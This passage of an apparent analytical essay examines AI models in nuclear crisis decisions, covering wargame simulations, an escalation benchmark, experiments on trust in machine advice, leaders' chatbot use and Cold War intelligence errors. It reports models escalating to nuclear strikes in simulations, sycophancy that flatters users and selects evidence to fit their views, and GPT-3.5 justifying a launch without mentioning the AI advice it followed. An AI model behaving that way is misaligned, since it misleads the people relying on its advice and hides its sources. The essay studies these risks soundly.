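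The prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario told each leader that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack, that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate", and that hesitating meant annihilation. Another said that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that all options must be considered. All three full-scale wars happened in these two scenarios.

The first of these prompts put the probability of attack close to certainty and lowered the strike threshold by making a first strike seem to have almost no downside. A calm reasoner who believed it would strike too. The simulation therefore shows how models respond to an alarming briefing, but not that they would reach such a view by themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because a real adviser works from a briefing written by someone else, who may want a strike.

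The models were also playing leaders rather than advising them. One of the two leaders had a profile describing him as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, and a model can act that part without recommending recklessness to a real president. Payne replies that models given the same profiles behaved very differently from one another, and that each kept its own style whichever leader it played. This is a good answer to the claim that the profiles explain the differences between models, but we still don't know how much lower the overall level of escalation would have been with a different game. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident about every result, and that newer models may behave differently.

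### Models as advisers

A larger study six months later, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested what models recommend. It came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Two international-relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 covered escalation in a crisis, and the rest covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and how to stop other countries from building them.

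Each scenario left the country's name blank, so the researchers could put different states in the same situation. They asked each escalation question in three versions. One had no added text, and the other two said that the country's survival was at stake and raised either a strategic or a tactical nuclear strike as a possible response. Varying the countries and versions produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The escalation questions offered five options, shuffled each time: do not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

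The share of escalation answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both from Chinese developers. Nearly all of these answers recommended a nuclear threat. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, reached tactical nuclear use in all of its deadline games in the simulation but recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time in the benchmark. Each benchmark question was a single decision, with no opponent to respond and no later turns, and choosing a more severe option brought no advantage. Neither figure is the model's general tendency, so a government that wanted to know how GPT-5.2 would behave in its own crisis room would have to test it there, with its own prompts and documents.

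Jensen and colleagues did not put the benchmark's scenarios to human experts, so there is no baseline for judging whether 8% or 23% is too high. A sensible adviser might recommend a nuclear threat in some of these crises. But the models answered the same questions very differently, so a government that chooses a supplier is also choosing, probably unknowingly, how often its officials will see a nuclear threat among the recommendations.

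### Who is asking, and how many times

The models' recommendations depended heavily on which state they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of these differences may be sound. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion, so recommending nuclear options more often may fit its policy. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the differences bias because they have no neutral standard to judge them against.

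The pattern could still matter to the other side. If the CIA's chatbots that simulate foreign leaders share it, they might answer with a nuclear threat more often than the evidence justifies when an analyst asks how North Korea would respond to an ultimatum. An American president who heard such a forecast might raise his estimate of the danger. This is a guess, since the benchmark tested recommendations, not forecasts.

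Adding the sentences about national survival and a strategic strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change. So a staff officer who wrote "our survival is at stake" at the top of a question could get a more forceful answer from some models, even if he only meant to stress urgency.

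The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. More than three-quarters of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from such prompts, so it leaned towards nuclear options less consistently than its overall rate suggests.

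A more consistent model isn't necessarily more restrained, though. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, too. Part of the inconsistency comes from the test, because the researchers used a setting that lets models vary their wording and choices. An operator could choose a stricter setting.

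A model that gives inconsistent advice is easy to misuse. An aide who favours a nuclear threat could ask a model what to do and, if it recommended a conventional response, ask again. On roughly a quarter of the benchmark's questions, five attempts would have given him both kinds of answer, and he could show the president the one he preferred. Two offices that asked the same question in good faith could also receive opposite recommendations, and each might believe that the model's advice supported its position.

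Jensen and colleagues tested whether limiting models to fixed options skewed the results by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those answers they mostly proposed combinations or conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, that the researchers could match to one of the original options. The fixed options therefore distorted the escalation results only moderately. They had a larger effect on the arms control results, where models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

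A model's behaviour in a crisis test is also of little use for predicting its advice on slower matters. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. All the prompts were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when told to reason in Japanese.

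### Following a machine, and refusing to

People can make two opposite mistakes with machine advice. One is automation bias. The other is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's output because it comes from a machine, even when it is good. Both have killed people. In 2003 the automated identification system of American Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings played a part. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct reading from the ship's own combat system, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

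*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting. Its participants were 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They told some participants that the adviser had been tested extensively and others that testing was still under way.

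People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After AI advice, about 20% of those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer, compared with 25% of people in the middle and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The 16% figure probably rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. Because half of the recommendations were correct, these figures show how much people relied on the AI, not how often they were wrong to do so.

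If this pattern holds for politicians, a leader who has used a chatbot for a year and learned some of the terms may be more easily swayed by AI than one who has never used a chatbot. People were also about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft.

### Cadets

Soldiers might respond differently from the public, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also under 26 and had been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

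Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public did. Of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated the chance of following it at 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The finding on algorithm aversion is less solid than it looks. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, 3,510 in total, and received AI advice in about 45% of them. That is roughly 1,580 trials, almost exactly the number in the analysis (1,592).

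The analysis therefore seems to include every trial with AI advice, not only those where the AI disagreed with the person. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly. The researchers say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The result is best read as evidence that cadets, despite their training, were no more likely than other people to take good advice.

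Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was said to be still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see the greater trust in the tested system as well calibrated. Tested systems usually do deserve more confidence, but in the experiment the "tested" system was wrong just as often as the other, so cadets were trusting a label. Anyone able to attach a false label could exploit that trust, as could an adversary who tampered with a system that was then certified.

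The comparison has other limits. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were volunteers, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. They started out better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They are also students in their early twenties with no command experience. The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study cannot establish this.

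### A false alarm

In September 1983 a computer alerted Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, that American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged the alert to be false. In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao put 113 people in a similar position, but on the American side and with North Korea as the suspected attacker.

Participants went through five crises, with a minute and 45 seconds in each to read 25 warning signs, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment, written by Tao, that they believed came from an AI trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how reliable the AI was. It was reliable all four times for one group, but for another it made one serious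 error, reporting a high risk when there was clearly little. In the fifth crisis the warning signs were mostly reassuring, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

Of the people who had seen only a reliable AI, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had watched the AI fail. These percentages fit 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 people, so the main result rests on about eight extra people launching. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large, but with such small groups the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

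Participants also tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above roughly 61%, close to the 60% strike threshold in the earlier example. The AI's estimate of 67% was just above that, so participants who accepted it had a reason to strike by their own standard, even if the AI hadn't changed how they weighed the consequences.

Tao acknowledges that the experiment had no group with a human adviser. People might have followed a trusted general who gave the same figure, in which case the experiment shows the effect of any trusted advice. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. Tao thinks real officials might be more careful because so much is at stake, or less careful because they would be under stress and might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four rounds.

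The most worrying result is that people in this experiment stopped checking the AI once they trusted it. People come to trust a system that has been right for years in the same way, and nuclear attacks are so rare that an early-warning system could have a perfect record without ever having faced a real one. Seeing the system fail once brought launches back to the level of people without AI, but participants had seen the failure only minutes earlier, and nobody knows how long their caution would last.

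Tao also ran the experiment on two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without the AI's assessment, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With it, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the decision by describing the warning signs as high-risk and didn't mention the AI's advice. These models are far behind current ones, but if newer models do the same, a government that used one AI to check another could mistake the second AI's agreement for independent confirmation, because its explanation would leave out the first AI's advice.

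### Officials and experts in simulations

The people in these experiments decided alone, whereas leaders usually decide with others. There is less evidence about groups, and it is mixed. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European officials, published *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), which describes a workshop where former military advisers, analysts, behavioural scientists and technology developers played through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times.

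In the first round, participants had only diplomacy, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added an AI tool that pointed out where bias might enter a decision but made no recommendations. Participants trusted AI when it supported what they already thought and otherwise dismissed it. Some said AI gave them confidence, while others complained that they did not know what it was optimising for.

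Pogrebna and Paul call AI a "bias modulator" because it sometimes strengthened overconfidence and sometimes exposed unnoticed assumptions. Their evidence is participants' own accounts of their behaviour. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so by the third round they had already seen the crisis twice, which makes it hard to tell how much of any change came from the AI tool.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, ran a simulation of a Taiwan crisis that had more hopeful results. The leaders in it slowed down to question the AI's advice, contrary to the common assumption that AI will speed up decisions. This suggests that a leader surrounded by advisers may debate an unfamiliar system's advice with them. But it was a single exercise, and a president with ten minutes to decide would not have the time for such questions that a crisis lasting days allows. Leaders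 may also stop asking them once the system is familiar.

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues according to its abstract that decision-support systems push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions on the use of force and by making an uncertain situation look certain. Both effects could occur even if the model itself did not favour aggression. The argument is theoretical, supported by reported uses of AI for choosing targets in Gaza and Ukraine, and the Carnegie exercise is a counterexample to the claim about speed. The claim about certainty fits Tao's result better, because a figure of 67% looks like a measurement even when nothing in the 25 warning signs supports it.

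### A leaning model and a trusting reader

Models in the benchmark recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Tao's participants launched about 23 percentage points more often when a system they trusted told them to. Multiplying these figures would give fewer than one additional strike for every 200 times someone asked a model for advice in a crisis, but that estimate may not be reliable.

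This figure understates the danger, because the same conditions probably raise both rates. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without deadlines but used them in every game with one, and people relied more on machine advice when the task was harder. The average over many mild crises is therefore a poor guide to the worst hour of a severe one, when a leader has the least time to check the advice and the model's prompt is most alarming.

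The calculation also leaves out nuclear threats, which the models recommended far more often. A leader would probably find it easier to approve a threat than a strike, but no experiment has measured how readily people follow advice to threaten. A threat can set off the mutual alarm that Schelling described.

Deference could also restrain leaders. Most models in the benchmark recommended conventional steps or no escalation most of the time, so a leader who tended to follow them would often hold back. Whether that would make crises safer depends on whether he trusts a model's advice equally when he disagrees with it, and the European workshop suggests that he may not. A hawkish leader could ignore nine cautious answers and act on a tenth that recommended escalation. The model would then have given him a reason, and perhaps some confidence, to do what he already wanted to do. This is a smaller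 effect than changing his mind, but in a crisis it may be enough to lead him to escalate.

Nobody has yet given senior officials a current model that leans one way and measured what they decide. Existing work covers only parts of that experiment. Anthropic used a coin toss to decide which way its assistant would lean, but the analysts using it were assessing a farming programme. Tao's participants faced a nuclear decision, but most were not experts and the AI was a script. The European workshop presented experienced people with a nuclear crisis but had no comparison group.

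A useful experiment would randomly assign former ministers, generals and national security advisers to a model that favoured escalation, a model that favoured restraint, or a human adviser who made the same arguments. Without the human adviser, the experiment would have the same weakness as Tao's, because nobody could tell whether officials had trusted the AI or just the advice. It would record each person's estimate of the chance of attack separately from their decision, since an AI can change one without the other. It would also need to run over several days, with other advisers in the room, because leaders normally take advice this way when they have time.

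## Flattery and private advice to leaders

An official can ask a commercial chatbot about a crisis on their own phone, and colleagues may never find out. The answer will probably lean towards what the official already thinks, because current models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the cost of accuracy.

### Officials who say they use chatbots

Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used AI tools such as ChatGPT "quite often", if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes him as asking them, among other things, what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". After critics objected, his spokesperson said he did not use sensitive information, as UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reported.

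Two months later Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "chat and I" had become "really close lately". The official transcript, U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), shows that he was asking the chatbot about leadership and about how people make personal decisions that affect their organisation and its readiness. He also said his command used AI for weekly reports and for prediction in logistics and intelligence. He named no operational decision that a chatbot had influenced.

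The most serious case so far concerns Donald Trump. In October 2026, TIME reported that he had spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, during a December 2025 meeting with Musk in the Oval Office (passage reproduced in Goddard 2026, *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*). Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the next month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

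No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). Grok's answer wasn't necessarily sycophantic, since its forecast seems to have been right. The reported effect on Trump's trust matters more, because Tao's false-alarm experiment suggests that a president who has seen one striking success may check the next answer less carefully. Trump has confirmed only that he uses AI. When reporters asked him in September what for, he replied, "I don't wanna tell you that," according to The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He’s Using AI For*.

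Emmanuel Macron, who can order a nuclear strike, told France 2 in June 2026 that he uses AI for lots of things but does not hand his decisions over to it. Rakt (2026), in *Moi, j'utilise bien sûr l'intelligence artificielle*, reports that he uses only the chatbot made by the French company Mistral. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told the broadcaster ERR that he has AI summarise articles, alert him to events and draft simple presentations, and that its output needs checking.

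Other officials avoid chatbots at work. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used one for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to a freedom-of-information response described in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice and suggestions of podcasts to appear on.

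These accounts show that some heads of government, including at least two who control nuclear forces, regularly ask commercial chatbots questions. None of the accounts mentions nuclear weapons, and most rely on what the officials chose to disclose. Nobody outside the leaders' offices knows whether they would consult a chatbot in a crisis.

### How training produces agreement

A model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but does not teach it any particular way to treat a user. Its makers then show people pairs of replies to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model gives its replies higher scores.

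Even if raters only slightly prefer agreement, this process can amplify that preference. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. The standard method turns this into a score gap of about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55/45. Developers also apply a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by *e* to the power of 0.2/0.1, or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree about 88% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum and raters reward other qualities too, so the figure only illustrates the mechanism.

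In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a large set of comparisons in which people chose between AI replies. They found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model praise almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in trials with users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

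Former British prime minister Boris Johnson, who uses ChatGPT for the books he is writing, told Al Arabiya that he loves how it always calls him brilliant and his questions clever, according to Observador's *Boris Johnson revelou recorrer ao ChatGPT para escrever livros* (2025). He was partly joking, but a thumbs-up from a user who enjoys praise is the kind of signal that OpenAI had added.

### How common it is

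Measurements of sycophancy vary widely because researchers mean different things by it. In a study published in Science in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done about 49% more often than people did. One set of cases came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided they were, the models still took their side about half the time.

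Fanous and colleagues ran a narrower test in 2025, objecting to answers that three models had given to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58% of cases. In three-quarters of these, the objection was correct. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15% of all cases, but this is the kind of change to worry about in an adviser.

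Newer models do better on some tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time on questions designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. But in October 2025 Petrov and colleagues asked models to prove mathematical statements that the researchers had subtly altered to make them false. GPT-5 did best of the models they tested, but still produced a "proof" 29% of the time. A leader who asks for the evidence that an attack is coming makes a similar request, because the question assumes the conclusion. False premises in mathematics can also be caught with certainty, which is rarely possible with claims about an adversary's intentions.

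### What it does to users

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or a more critical one. Those who used the agreeable model became more convinced they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

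In a separate 2025 study, Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political issues such as gun control with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as heavily biased.

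Rathje's team also separated two parts of sycophancy. People enjoyed the warm validation, but the one-sided facts made them more certain. A chatbot that no longer praised users could therefore still harden their views through its choice of evidence. The earlier example of ten true reports involved the same selective reporting, except that here the user's own opinion determines the selection.

In both studies the researchers set how agreeable the chatbot would be, so the results show how sycophancy affects people but give little evidence of how sycophantic an ordinary model would be. The conversations were short, and the participants were members of the public who had never held office.

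### Two leaders ask the same question

In a hypothetical crisis, a nuclear-armed neighbour has threatened to attack unless a leader's troops leave a disputed border, and has moved missile launchers out of their garrisons. Before consulting anyone, a leader inclined to see a bluff would put the chance of attack at 5%, while one inclined to see an attack would put it at 40%. Either would strike first if their estimate rose above 60%.

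Suppose two leaders ask the same model what the launcher movements mean. The model has the ten reports from the earlier example, five alarming and five reassuring, which cancel out for anyone who reads them all. It has also stored months of conversations in which one leader called the neighbour a blusterer and the other called him a fanatic. Its answer to each leader contains nothing false, but it features four reports that fit that leader's view and two that don't.

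| | Leader who sees a bluff | Leader who sees an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before asking | 5% | 40% |
| Reports in the answer | 2 alarming, 4 reassuring | 4 alarming, 2 reassuring |
| Estimate after asking | 1% | 73% |
| Estimate from all ten reports | 5% | 40% |

The second leader is now past his strike threshold. The first is dangerous too, because he may keep his troops at the border and ignore a real threat. Each answer would look balanced because it contained some contrary evidence. A leader who suspected that the model had chosen its evidence to suit him could correct for it, but the people in Rathje's experiments saw the chatbot that agreed with them as the unbiased one.

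Suppose the two men are on opposite sides of the border, each with a similar assistant. The one who is sure the threat is a bluff leaves his troops in place. His rival, who expects an attack, sees those troops as preparation for one and disperses more launchers, which the first man's assistant can present as more bluster. Schelling's reciprocal fear can start with only one nervous side, and here the first man is too relaxed to reassure his rival.

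Both may also find it harder to offer a way out. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A leader who has become surer that he is in the right would presumably find it harder to make such a concession, if Cheng's findings on personal quarrels carry over to states. They may carry over poorly, because refusing to compromise with a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of a leader's capital city, a far greater risk than he takes by refusing to apologise to a friend.

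A mild real case comes from South Korea, where President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend cabinet meetings. According to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026), opposition lawmaker Na Kyung-won then said she had received a warning from Gemini that his justification could threaten the agencies' political neutrality, and she accused him of framing his question to get a favourable reply. His office said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to make government decisions. Sycophancy would explain the difference between the two answers, but so would chance, since chatbots can answer identical questions differently. The public learned of the contradiction only because both politicians published the answers they had received.

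### What is different about private advice

A written estimate circulates, so rival agencies can object to it and historians can read it decades later. When a leader consults a chatbot alone, nobody else is there to point out the three reassuring reports its answer left out. The leader may also forget where an idea came from, since far more of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment used the assistant's arguments than named it as a source.

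A record of a leader's chatbot conversations usually exists, though perhaps only on a company's servers. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump that he must preserve his and his staff's chatbot conversations as presidential records. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they also asked about conversations on commercial platforms outside the White House's own record-keeping. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves everything the law requires. The National Archives has told federal agencies to keep AI results that they rely on in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Even complete archives would help historians more than they would help an adviser who needs to know immediately what the president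 has just read.

Many chatbots also remember their users. In 2025, Jain and colleagues tested whether this makes models more agreeable, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A stored profile of the user raised the rate of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for a small OpenAI model. These figures are rough because the study had so few users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

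Over months, a leader might tell a chatbot that he fears looking weak, or that he never forgave an ally for a past betrayal. A model trained to please him could then describe a blockade as timid or a strike as resolute, even if no one had told it to promote a strike. Remembering these conversations could also make the chatbot more helpful, for instance by letting it remind him that he was just as sure last spring of an attack that never came. No published experiment has tested the effect of a year of such disclosures.

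### Confidants and narrow circles

Leaders have long had private advisers who knew their weaknesses. Woodrow Wilson relied for years on Colonel Edward House, who held no office for most of that time. In their 1956 study of the two men, Alexander and Juliette George argued that House kept his influence by praising Wilson generously and dropping a subject when Wilson resisted. But House had rivals, including Wilson's wife, Edith, who told her husband that she distrusted House. Wilson broke with House in 1919, after House had compromised with the Allies at the Paris peace talks. We know about House's methods because he kept a diary.

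Groupthink is the best-known theory of what happens when a leader's circle becomes insular. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972 that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop testing their plans. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, and shield the leader from unwelcome information. His examples included the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, and he cited Kennedy's advisers in the missile crisis as a group that avoided groupthink.

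Critics objected that Janis had mostly started with known disasters and looked for groupthink in them. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, using records declassified later, argued that Kennedy and Johnson had worried above all about the political damage of looking weak, and that this explained their choices better than a wish for harmony. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of a dozen decisions. They largely agreed with Janis about which groups had shown symptoms of groupthink, but found that faulty procedures predicted those symptoms, while cohesion and stress did not. Such faults included a leader stating his preference early or a group having no method for weighing alternatives.

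If Tetlock's team is right, a leader's fondness for his chatbot matters less than whether talking to it replaces a proper decision procedure. A president who consults a chatbot at midnight and then sits through two hours of argument in the morning does little harm, provided his advisers haven't all consulted the same model. But if he arrives with his mind made up, he has committed the fault that best predicted groupthink, and his advisers might not know that a chatbot helped strengthen his opinion.

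### The oldest problem at court

A sceptic could say that none of this is new, since courtiers have always flattered rulers and some had more to gain from it than a chatbot does. An aide who contradicts the president can lose his job. A model has no career to protect, so a leader could ask it for objections, as Kristersson's question about thinking "the complete opposite" shows. This might give an insecure leader the first honest objection he hears if his staff are afraid to disagree with him.

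Few leaders have many frank and fearless advisers, which weakens the comparison between such an adviser and a sycophantic chatbot. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin reportedly consulted only a handful of people, and a chatbot was not the cause. Komsomolskaya Pravda has reported that he does not use AI personally.

People usually know that a courtier wants something and discount his praise, but they seem to trust a machine's agreement more. Courtiers also compete, so a flatterer who favours a strike may face another who favours a blockade. A chatbot flatters whoever is using it, and the leader, his deputy and his counterpart across the border could all be using the same one.

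It is easy to tell an assistant to disagree, and designed disagreement might be a useful remedy. But if the choice is left to individual leaders, those who most need to give the instruction are probably the least likely to do so, because people in Rathje's experiments preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. Disagreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the leader who started at 40% had ordered his assistant to oppose him, and it had passed on two alarming reports and four reassuring ones, his estimate would have fallen to 14%. That is as far from what the ten reports justify as a flattering assistant might have taken him, and it would be the worse mistake if the launchers were about to fire.

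## Slow distortion of threat estimates over years

Even if both leaders on the disputed border had read all ten reports, one would still have put the chance of attack at 5% and the other at 40%. Temperament explains part of a gap like that. The rest comes from the threat estimates each leader has received from his government over the years, which staffs revise every few months. A small slant in each revision can add up to a large error. This slow distortion can happen without AI or any intention to deceive, and it affected both American and Soviet intelligence during the Cold War.

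### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies had few photographs of Soviet territory and could not count these intercontinental missiles. They estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would want about that many. In December 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have 500 by the early 1960s.

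When the missiles did not appear, the agencies mostly postponed the expected build-up and kept the assumption behind it. By August 1960 the Air Force was forecasting 200 missiles for mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that autumn on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the real number at about four.

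The Air Force's high estimate of the Soviet force supported its case for more American bombers and missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Although Moscow had barely started building missiles, the agencies argued about how fast it was building them. Even the Army and Navy, which had no reason to support the Air Force's budget, gave a figure more than ten times too high.

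President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found hardly any Soviet missile sites. The flights became public in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down one of the planes, but Eisenhower kept their findings secret. Voters who heard Kennedy's claim that autumn therefore did not know the best evidence against it.

### Team B

After 1961 the agencies erred the other way. For much of the 1960s they expected the Soviet Union to build fewer missiles than it did, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. Critics of the CIA took this as proof of complacency. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who review the agencies' work, pressed for an independent check. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three outside teams study the secret evidence. The best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes,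 examined Soviet aims and is the one people now usually mean by "Team B". The organisers had picked members who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

Team B complained that CIA analysts counted weapons, neglected Soviet military doctrine, and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. These were fair criticisms, but Team B's own forecasts were often worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by any means other than sound, and suggested that the evidence might be missing because such a system was already in service. Under this reasoning, the threat estimate rises whether or not analysts find evidence, so it can never fall.

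The official estimate that year was gloomier than the one before. Historians disagree about how much Team B contributed to the change, since the Soviet Union was also deploying new missiles. A later CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. A second opinion can add to a distortion if the people giving it all lean the same way.

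### Operation RYAN

The missile gap and Team B mostly concerned how many weapons the Soviet Union had or would build, while Moscow's largest error of the period was over whether the United States was about to attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made the search for signs of such an attack the KGB's top priority, in an operation that became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

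The fullest official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had earlier pressed for Team B. The National Security Archive obtained its release in 2015 after a 12-year effort. The board's staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but they had no access to Soviet archives and relied heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who defected to Britain.

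According to the review, the KGB developed a computer model in the 1970s to compare the two superpowers and began running it in 1979. The model contained 40,000 weighted items covering military, political and economic strength, and about 200 people kept them up to date. It fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and considered 70 a comfortable margin. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

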